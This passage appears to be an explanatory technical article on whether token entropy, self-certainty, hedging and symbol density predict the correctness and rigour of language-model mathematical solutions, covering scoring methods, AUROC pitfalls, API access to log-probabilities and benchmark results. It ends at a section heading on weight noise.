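# Token uncertainty, hedging and symbolic derivation as signs of reasoning quality in language models

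## What do token uncertainty, hedging and rigour mean?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a mathematical problem, a current model usually writes out a solution before it states an answer, mixing equations with ordinary sentences and words such as "maybe" and "wait". Researchers have looked for signs of faulty reasoning in three features of this output: how widely the model spreads its probabilities over what could come next (token uncertainty), how often the model qualifies its claims (hedging), and how much of the text is symbolic derivation rather than prose.

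Token uncertainty and hedging are appealing measures because they are easy to compute. Checking a proof takes an expert or a formal verification system, and often a lot of time, but counting the word "maybe" or adding up probabilities the model already computes needs none of these. Experiments can test whether such measures are related to reasoning quality, but the answer depends heavily on how one defines uncertainty and good reasoning.

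### Tokens, entropy and reasoning traces

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, write this distribution as p(v_t | v_<t, θ), where v_<t stands for the tokens so far and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

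Token entropy measures how widely the next-token distribution spreads:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If only two tokens have nonzero probability, 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. When one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero. A related quantity, token confidence, is the negative mean log-probability of the k most likely tokens. Unlike entropy, it is high when one token dominates.

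Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, but the possible tokens need not express different claims. If a model gives "so", "hence" and "therefore" a probability of one third each, the entropy is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, which is higher than for the coin toss above, although all three words lead into the same equation. If it gives 0.99 to a wrong digit and 0.01 to the right one, the entropy is only 0.056 nats, although the more likely digit is wrong. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to match the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, reports the same problem in practice. High single-token entropy often fell on punctuation and function words, while "but" and "however", which can mark a real turn in an argument, sometimes had very low entropy. Averaging entropy over four to eight neighbouring tokens located these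 turns better.

A model's reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether the trace is valid. A correct guess after flawed reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by valid reasoning.

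### Probabilities, hedges and symbols

Hedging appears in the text itself, unlike token uncertainty, which lies in the numbers behind it. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "might" or "I think", that weakens commitment to a claim. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) adopts the linguist Ken Hyland's wording, "the writer withholding full commitment to statements". It is unclear how much a given hedge weakens commitment. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people to put a lower and an upper bound on the confidence that a phrase conveys. For English phrases, the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average, and the ratings also differed between languages.

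A reflection word is a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" with which a model appears to reconsider. The model's new approach may well be the right one. Studies do not always separate reflection words from hedges. For instance, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" together as hedging expressions, so interpreting a result about "hedging" requires knowing which words the study counted.

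Token probabilities and hedges can give conflicting signs of uncertainty. A model might write "I think the answer is 12" with a probability of 0.98 on both "think", which is part of a common phrase, and "12". The sentence contains a hedge but has almost no entropy. Terranova and colleagues therefore measure the two signals separately. Anyone with the text can count hedges, but companies often do not release the token probabilities of their commercial models.

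The remaining signal is the mix of symbols and prose. Its simplest measure is symbol density, the share of a text made up of mathematical symbols. This signal is related to the token probabilities. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted tokens by type in five open models' solutions to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models included Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In every model, tokens made of mathematical symbols, digits or formatting had higher average certainty than tokens made of ordinary words. A solution with more equations can therefore have higher average certainty, even if the equations are wrong.

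### A right answer, a valid step, a rigorous argument

"Good reasoning" is ambiguous too. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid. The same step turns 26/64 into 2/4, or 0.5, when the true value is about 0.41. A grader who checks only final answers would pass the 16/64 solution, but one who checks the steps would fail it.

The example of the cancelled 6s comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators examined correct answers from a version of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, that the researchers had trained on final answers alone. The annotators sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical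 coincidences like the cancelled 6s, and 21 were what the researchers call miracle steps, where a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right expression.

Stronger models also gave false positives, meaning right answers with unsound solutions. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by faulty routes, the false-positive rate was 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini, both 2025 models. Mang and colleagues picked those problems because they tend to produce unsound solutions, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often false positives occur in general.

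In the opposite case, a solution has ten valid steps, but a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. A signal that correctly marked most of the steps as sound would look like a failure to anyone scoring it against the answer.

A step in an argument is valid if it follows from what is given or already shown, and an argument is rigorous if every step is valid. An argument can consist almost entirely of valid steps and still fail. Suppose a solution has to show that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n. It correctly computes 2, 6 and 12 for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that the claim holds for every n. Each calculation would pass a line-by-line check, and the conclusion is true, but it does not follow from three cases. A rigorous solution could write n² + n as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even.

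Philosophers of mathematics have found rigour hard to define precisely. Burgess and De Toffoli (2022), in *What Is Mathematical Rigor?*, use the word for the quality that separates genuine proofs from flawed ones and from arguments that only make a result plausible. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes what he calls the standard view, that a proof is rigorous if and only if one can routinely translate it into a formal proof, a chain of explicit steps that a machine could check. The meaning of "routinely" is disputed, because formalising published proofs often takes ingenuity. But almost nobody thinks that a rigorous proof has to look formal. Burgess and De Toffoli note that journal proofs skip many steps, rely on what the reader already knows, and sometimes cover a case just by calling it similar to the previous one.

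A grader needs a rule for which omissions count. Under the grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a proof may omit routine algebra that a competent reader could fill in, and may cite well-known theorems without proving them. A gap is critical if the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) is stricter and counts the whole proof as wrong if it contains any calculation error or logical flaw. A self-correcting typo would pass under the first policy but might well fail under the second. Any claim that a signal "predicts rigour" therefore depends on the grading rule used.

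### The intuition under test

The idea linking the signals to the targets is that a model writes out a derivation with certainty when it can derive the result, and fills the gap with hedged prose when it cannot. High entropy, frequent hedges and few equations would then all be signs of the same missing derivation.

People have a similar intuition about human writing. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that proofs written as literary prose obscure their own logic and that this leads to errors. But Lamport's example, a sentence from a calculus textbook by Michael Spivak, weakens the strong form of the intuition, because Lamport grants that it belongs to a correct proof, though one the reader has to extract from the prose. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* quotes Greg Myers's remark that a claim without a hedge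 in a research article is probably not a statement of new knowledge, which suggests that hedging there is a sign of competence.

The assumption that certainty comes from derivation is weak for language models, because certainty can also come from memory. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer problems without a reasoning trace and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The researchers consider memorisation during training a significant contributor to miracle steps. A model that can recall the answer could state it confidently at the end of a derivation that does not work.

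Hesitation is also an unreliable sign of trouble, because a model has to reconsider its work to catch its own mistakes. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, looked at individual traces by open reasoning models of seven and eight billion parameters on hard mathematics benchmarks. They found that words such as "but", "alternatively" and "wait" may be more frequent in correct traces, and that wrong traces may be concise.

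### How to score a signal

Researchers usually measure how well a signal separates good solutions from bad with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct solution scores higher in three of the four correct–incorrect pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that incorrect solutions tend to score higher than correct ones.

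A signal can differ greatly on average between right and wrong answers and still have a low AUROC. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of factual errors and overconfidence, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a statistically significant difference. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56, only slightly above the chance level of 0.5.

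When solutions to different problems are pooled, a score can have a high AUROC just because it tracks which problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten solutions to each. Nine solutions to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One solution to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Across the 100 correct–incorrect pairs, the correct solution scores higher in 81 and ties in 18, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question, every solution has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help anyone choose between solutions.

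Within-problem AUROC avoids this by comparing only solutions to the same problem and then averaging over problems. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, an average of 99% of correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions, so a pooled figure is almost entirely a comparison across questions. The within-problem measure has a smaller sample, however, because it excludes problems that the model always or never solves. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 200 competition problems from the MATH500 benchmark, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Only 31 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare.

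Calibration is the agreement between stated or computed confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to ten answers and eight are right, it is calibrated on those ten. If six are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. A calibrated model may still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item, which makes it almost perfectly calibrated but gives it an AUROC of 0.5. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gives a right answer 0.99 and a wrong one 0.98, the ranking is perfect, but its average confidence is 0.985 when only half of its answers are right.

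Calibration also requires a score that can be read as a probability. An entropy of 0.4 nats or a rate of three hedges per page doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. Even the confidence percentages that models give are often on the wrong scale, which is why Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

### Measure or correlate

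A signal can have a high AUROC against final answers, even within problems, without measuring reasoning quality. Wrong solutions tend to differ from right ones in many ways, and a signal may reflect any of them. Length is an obvious candidate, since longer texts have room for more hedges. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports an AUROC of 0.807 for the count of hedging expressions, using Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. After the researchers removed the part of the count that output length predicts, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. On that model and benchmark, the hedge count correlated with errors because of length.

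A measure of reasoning quality would have to meet a stricter standard. It should distinguish sound from unsound solutions when difficulty and length are equal. It should track whether the steps are valid, even when the answer is right by luck. Its score should not change when someone rewords a sound argument, but should drop when someone makes the argument invalid and otherwise keeps the wording the same.

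Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried the last of these. They sampled ten solutions per question, shuffled the steps within each, recomputed probability-based scores on the shuffled text, and used those scores to pick a solution. If the scores depended on each step following from the one before, shuffling should have made the choice little better than random. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, accuracy was 95.6% with the steps in order and 95.6% with them shuffled. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because a model that solves nearly all of a benchmark probably produces few wrong solutions for a score to rule out. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where the same model does much worse, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, which suggests that step order did affect the scores there.

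## How does token uncertainty become a score for a whole solution?

When a model writes a 2,000-token solution, it computes 2,000 next-token distributions, each over a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 tokens. To turn these into a score, one has to choose how to reduce each distribution to a number and how to combine the numbers. Both steps lose information, so two reasonable scores can rank the same solutions differently.

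### From a distribution to a number

The simplest scores use only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. For a solution y of n tokens, written in response to a problem x, the mean log-probability is

(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x, y_<i), summed over the n tokens.

Researchers average token log-probabilities because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If every token has probability 0.9, a 100-token solution has a probability of about 0.00003 and a 200-token solution less than one in a billion, but both have a mean log-probability of −0.105. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability. When every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens each time. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that both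 measures select the same solution, because the one with the highest mean log-probability always has the lowest perplexity.

Mean log-probability depends partly on which tokens are randomly picked. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log-probability is −0.105 when the software picks the first and −2.303 when it picks the second. The entropy is 0.325 nats either way, because it averages the negative log-probability over both tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Mean entropy, the average of token entropy over a solution, therefore measures how uncertain the model was before each pick, not how unlikely the chosen tokens were.

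Entropy can mislead when a little probability is scattered over many tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues describe a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary that gives "the" a probability of 0.95 and divides the other 0.05 roughly evenly among the remaining tokens. The entropy is about 0.74 nats, slightly more than the 0.69 nats of a tie between two tokens, even though the model is nearly certain in the first case and undecided in the second. The researchers also compute the Bernoulli variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is 0.0475 in the first case and 0.25, its maximum, in the tie. But the variance is also low for very unlikely tokens, so a token with probability 0.02 scores about 0.02 and looks more certain than one with probability 0.95. That should seldom matter in their experiments, because the software always picked the most likely token.

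Another option is the probability margin. *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one minus the difference between the probability of the chosen token and that of the most likely alternative. The margin is 0.2 when those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when they are equal.

Kang and colleagues propose a different measure, self-certainty. They reason that a model with no idea what comes next would give every token the same probability, so the distance from that uniform distribution should indicate confidence. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Averaged over the solution, this gives

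self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ Σ log(V · p(j | x, y_<i)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the sums run over all n positions and all V tokens j. The score is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit. Kang and colleagues also prove that a small training step that makes a desired token more likely raises self-certainty at that position, provided the token is already likely enough. Ordinary training should therefore tend to raise self-certainty where a model has learned what to write.

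Self-certainty and entropy can rank the same distributions differently, because entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens share almost all the probability equally and the other two have one in a million each, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats, but the self-certainty also rises, to 5.87. The second distribution therefore counts as much more certain by self-certainty, even though its top two tokens are equally likely. With a real vocabulary, self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives to the many thousands of tokens it was never likely to write. Kang and colleagues preferred it mainly because it did better in their tests than entropy and perplexity.

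Token confidence comes from DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed for filtering out poor solutions. At position i it is

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j), summed over the k most likely tokens.

Token confidence is high when one token dominates because probabilities add up to one. If the most likely token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 must have very little, so their logarithms are large negative numbers. When k covers the whole vocabulary, token confidence equals self-certainty plus a constant, log V. Fu and colleagues also use "self-certainty" to mean the average of token confidence over a solution, but a top-k average leaves out nearly all of the vocabulary that Kang and colleagues' version uses. Token confidence can also be high when two tokens are about equally likely, if the rest of the top k are improbable enough.

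### Average, window or profile

Averaging entropy over a whole solution hides where the uncertainty was. Suppose one six-token solution has entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.1 nats, and another has 0.3 nats throughout, so both average 0.3. Most of the uncertainty in the first is at one token, which might be the digit on which the answer depends, while the second has mild uncertainty throughout, perhaps only about wording.

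Averaging over a sliding window distinguishes the two solutions. With windows of two tokens, the averages are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 for the first solution and 0.3 throughout for the second. A score based on the highest window average would therefore rate the first solution as less certain, at 0.7 against 0.3. With windows of three tokens the highest averages are 0.5 and 0.3, and with windows of six they are equal.

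Kang and colleagues defend the plain average by arguing that an early mistake lowers self-certainty in later steps, so the average falls even if the mistake itself took only a few tokens. They compare two solutions to x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)(x − 4), and the other uses the quadratic formula and correctly gets 6 ± 2√5. The average self-certainty was 14.49 for the wrong solution and 17.02 for the right one. In the wrong solution, the line "x = 4" follows correctly from the bad factorisation but scored lower than it, 13.91 against 14.98. Perplexity slightly favoured the wrong solution. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the idea, and the same paper includes a counterexample. In a word problem about the price of 16 glasses, the response with the highest self-certainty of six misread the question and answered $12.50 instead of $64.

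Fu and colleagues take the opposite view, that a breakdown can be local and an average can mask it. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and calls the result group confidence. The windows overlap, so a new one ends at each token. Fu and colleagues then summarise the windows, or the tokens themselves, in three ways:

- Lowest group confidence is the confidence of the single least confident window.
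- Bottom-10% group confidence is the mean over the tenth of the windows with the lowest confidence.
- Tail confidence skips the sliding windows and averages over a fixed stretch at the end of the trace, such as the last 2,048 tokens.

The first two are meant to catch passages where confidence drops sharply, which the researchers associate with repeated "wait", "however" and "think again". Tail confidence is based on their observation that long traces often get worse towards the end, where the model states its conclusion. Software can also track the lowest window while the model is still writing, and so stop a poor attempt early.

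These windows are too long to detect one uncertain token. If a single token's entropy rises from 0.1 to 1.3 nats, the mean over two tokens rises by 0.6, but the mean over 2,048 tokens rises by only 0.0006. DeepConf's lowest window therefore finds long uncertain passages. The bottom-10% score may also reflect only one part of a trace, because neighbouring windows share almost all their tokens. A 10,000-token trace has 7,953 complete windows of 2,048 tokens, and the lowest 795 could all come from one stretch of about 2,800 tokens.

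Grünefeld and colleagues keep more information about how uncertainty changes over a solution. Their uncertainty trace profile describes the series of uncertainty measurements with five numbers. Three are means, taken over the first 25%, the middle 50% and the last 25% of the trace. The fourth is the slope of the straight line that best fits the series, which is negative if the model tends to become more certain as it goes. The fifth is r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 if uncertainty changes perfectly steadily and close to 0 if it fluctuates without a steady trend.

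For the six-token solution with the spike, the slope is 0.034 nats per token and r² is 0.017. The low r² shows that a straight line fits the series poorly, although the slope alone would suggest a slight rise in uncertainty. If the spike came one token earlier, the slope would be −0.034. For the solution with a constant 0.3, the slope is zero and r² is undefined because the values don't vary.

To turn the profile's five numbers into a score, Grünefeld and colleagues trained classifiers on solutions already marked right or wrong to learn how much each number should count. They trained a separate classifier for each of five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on each of two datasets. Separate training matters because the same feature can mean different things in different models. Correct traces tended to have the higher r² in Llama 3.1 (8B), while incorrect ones did in the reasoning models.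 Scoring a solution from its profile therefore requires marked examples, unlike scoring it with mean log-probability, self-certainty or the DeepConf scores.

### Scores that need more than one pass

All the scores so far, except some of the series in the profile, come from a single forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into next-token distributions. But you can't tell from one distribution why it is spread out. If someone asks the model to name a UK city, the probabilities should be spread over many cities however much the model knows, because there are many right answers. If someone asks what 17 × 23 equals, a spread suggests that the model doesn't know.

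Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to the data, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which is due to the model. In principle, more training could reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing several versions of the model that all fit what it has learned. The uncertainty is due to the data if every version gives the same spread-out distribution, and due to the model if each version gives one token a high probability but the token differs between versions.

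Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, produce the versions by adding small random changes to the weights, the parameters that multiply signals inside the model. The later conference version of the paper calls the method *TokUR*. At each position it computes three quantities:

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = the average of H(p_m) over the versions

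model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Here p_m is the next-token distribution from version m, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. If two versions both give two tokens 0.5 each, the total is 0.693 nats, the data part is also 0.693, and the model part is zero. If one version gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 each, so the total is the same. But each version has an entropy of 0.325, so the data part is 0.325 and the model part is 0.368. Ordinary entropy, computed on the averaged distribution, can't distinguish the two cases.

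In principle, the split also handles synonyms. If every version gives "so", "hence" and "therefore" a probability of one third each, all of that uncertainty counts toward the data part, and the model part is zero.

The random changes are low-rank, meaning they alter a large matrix along only a few directions. For a weight matrix W₀, the perturbed matrix is W₀ + U′εᵀ, where U′ contains the first eight columns from the singular value decomposition of W₀ and ε contains random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. By default, Zhang and colleagues draw five samples and perturb only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly the model weighs each earlier token. The unperturbed model writes the solution, so the noise affects only the uncertainty measurement. They then average each kind of uncertainty over the solution's tokens.

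They chose not to measure uncertainty over all the complete solutions the model might write, because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length and because the result would describe the problem, not any particular solution. Every attempt at a problem would get the same score, so the score couldn't be used to pick the better attempt.

*TokUR*'s estimate of model uncertainty depends on the chosen noise. A true estimate would use the range of weights that the training data support, but Zhang and colleagues consider this infeasible for a large language model, so they change the weights at random instead. With less noise, the changed versions of the model would agree more, and the estimated model uncertainty would shrink even though the model had learned nothing.

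Grünefeld and colleagues estimate the same thing without drawing random versions of the model. They compute the gradient of a token's probability, which is the set of rates at which the probability changes as each parameter changes, and use its squared length. A large value means that a small change to the model would change the probability a lot. Finding these rates takes a backward pass, a calculation that works back from the output.

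Wen and colleagues leave the weights alone and disturb the input. They add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model, and measure how much the probability of each written token changes. In the random version, they add Gaussian noise to every embedding in the problem and solution, repeat this several times, and take the variance of each token's log-probability. One noisy pass gives a new probability for every token at once, because each token depends only on those before it. The adversarial version replaces the repeated noise with a single step in a harmful direction:

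Ĥ = H − α · sign(∇ Σ log p(x_i | H))

H stands for the embeddings, α is a small constant, and the sum is over the tokens of the solution. The step moves each number in the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the solution less likely. Each token's score is the resulting drop in its log-probability. The calculation takes one backward and one forward pass.

This sensitivity differs from low probability. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 1.10, while one that falls from 0.1 to 0.09 scores only 0.11, even though the second token was less likely both before and after. Wen and colleagues want this difference because low probabilities often reflect how common a word is. In a Llama model's solution to a competition problem, the token with the lowest probability was a harmless "we" at the start of a sentence. The first real error was writing 216,000 as 2⁴ × 3³ × 5³ when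 the first exponent should be 6, and the perturbation score was high at the "4".

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They describe a token as sensitive if a small change to the embeddings would switch the model's choice to a rival, such as from "telling" to "lying" in a logic puzzle. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the distance to the point where the choice switches is at most C/‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the gradient and C is a constant. Because this is only an upper limit, high sensitivity implies that a rival is near, but a token with low sensitivity may have a near rival too.

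The measures so far concern the next token, but Grünefeld and colleagues also measure uncertainty about the eventual answer. They let the model finish, extract its final answer, then return to each point in the trace and compute how likely that answer was given only the text up to that point. For answers longer than one token, they use versions of the measures that cover the whole answer. A model might be unsure how to phrase a step while already giving its final answer a high probability, as we would expect if it had memorised the answer. Across their five models, gradient-based uncertainty about the next token tended to be higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones, while gradient-based uncertainty about the eventual answer tended to be lower.

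The measure requires a second forward and backward pass at every step, and it can be computed only after the model has answered. The full trace profile calculates its five features for each of six series, giving 30 features per solution. The series are entropy, Bernoulli variance and gradient-based uncertainty, each measured for the next token and for the eventual answer.

### Who can compute them?

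| Score | Access needed | Extra calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, perplexity, Bernoulli variance | Probability of each written token | None |
| Probability margin | Probabilities of the written token and its strongest rival | None |
| Token confidence, averaged or in windows | Top-k probabilities | None |
| Mean entropy, self-certainty | Full distribution | None |
| TokUR | Weights | Five perturbed versions of the model, by default |
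| Random embedding noise | Embeddings, in practice the weights | One forward pass per noise sample |
| Adversarial embedding change | Weights | One backward and one forward pass |
| Gradient-based uncertainty | Weights | A backward pass for each token |
| Uncertainty about the eventual answer | Weights | A forward and a backward pass at each step |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of this. Commercial interfaces give at most the probability of each written token and of a few alternatives, up to 20 at OpenAI. That is enough to compute mean log-probability, perplexity and token confidence with a small k. Users can recover only part of the entropy. In the example where "the" has probability 0.95 and the rest is scattered, a user who treated everything outside the list as a single token would get about 0.20 nats instead of 0.74. Users can't compute self-certainty, because it depends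 mostly on the tokens that the interface leaves out.

Even this limited access has shrunk. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, though some earlier OpenAI models did. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), users reported getting them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for several alternative tokens often failed. Users also quoted an error message from other GPT-5 models, according to which reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these three may still return log-probabilities.

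*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform would provide log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. By August 2026, a developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, had reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the omission was intended for all 3.X models.

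Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and does not return Claude's reasoning.

Even when a company supplies token probabilities, hidden reasoning limits what the scores can measure. In the OpenAI forum thread, the setting that returned log-probabilities applied to the output text, and the users' example requests had reasoning turned off. A score computed this way covers only the answer the user sees, not the long reasoning traces that DeepConf's 2,048-token windows were designed for.

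## How well do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers have tested these scores mostly on open models and on problems with a known final answer. On mathematics, the better scores usually reach an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.85. But a score that works well for one model can be no better than chance for another, or for the same model on a different kind of problem.

### Entropy on repeated attempts

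In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, attempt each of the 500 problems in MATH500 20 times. It got both right and wrong answers on 463 problems. For each of these, the researchers compared the average entropy of all tokens in the right solutions with that of all tokens in the wrong ones. The wrong solutions had the higher average on 88% of the problems. The median difference was 84% and the mean was 112%.

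Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this result, because each comparison is between solutions to the same problem. But the comparison uses group averages, which can differ reliably even when the scores of individual solutions overlap a lot. Suppose three right solutions have mean entropies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 nats and three wrong ones have 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The wrong group has the higher average, but if each right solution is paired with each wrong one, the wrong one has the higher entropy in only six of the nine pairs.

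Ding and colleagues report that mean entropy separates right from wrong individual solutions with an AUROC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.760). Mean entropy was 0.177 nats for right solutions and 0.371 for wrong ones. The AUROC was lower for more local measures, at 0.677 for the entropy of the single most uncertain token and 0.724 for the largest jump in entropy from one token to the next. All three AUROCs pool solutions to different problems, so they don't measure how well entropy would pick the best of 20 attempts at one problem.

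Wrong solutions also had higher entropy on problems the model usually got right than on those it rarely got right. A wrong answer to a very hard problem might therefore look fairly certain. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with *TokUR*, their method of adding noise to a model's weights. They sorted 5,500 problems into 11 levels of difficulty by how often another model failed them, and had Llama 3.2 (1B) try each one. *TokUR*'s AUROC stayed above 0.5 at every level but tended to fall as the problems got harder.

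### Trace profiles

Grünefeld and colleagues tested their uncertainty trace profiles on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. Each model wrote one solution per problem. The classifiers learned from four fifths of the solutions and predicted the rest, and the researchers rotated the parts so that every solution was tested once. These are the AUROCs for the simpler of their two classifiers, logistic regression, and for self-certainty:

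| Model | Profile, GSM8K | Self-certainty, GSM8K | Profile, ProntoQA | Self-certainty, ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |

The smallest model had the highest figure on GSM8K, 0.807. A classifier that used only the five features of next-token entropy reached 0.788 for the same model, so the other 25 features added little. For Llama 3.1, the five entropy features reached only 0.717, while the five features of gradient-based uncertainty reached 0.778.

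Profiles computed from the first 300 tokens reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that software could use these profiles to abandon a bad attempt early. However, solutions to grade-school problems are often only a few hundred tokens long, so 300 tokens may be most of the text. The result is little evidence of whether software could detect a failure 300 tokens into a trace of 20,000.

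On ProntoQA, the profiles separated right answers from wrong ones at close to chance level for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that GSM8K is older and probably appeared in the models' training data, while ProntoQA may be less familiar. If that is the reason, the profiles work best on problems that resemble a model's training data. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the profiles for Llama 3.1 did slightly better on ProntoQA than on GSM8K.

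Two self-certainty results for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K are hard to reconcile. Grünefeld and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.806 with the instruction-tuned 8B version. The prompts, choice of problems and code may have differed. Self-certainty is also very sensitive to how one combines the token scores. When Zhang and colleagues summed them over a solution instead of averaging them, the AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.264. I would not read much into either 0.491 or 0.806 alone.

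### Weight noise

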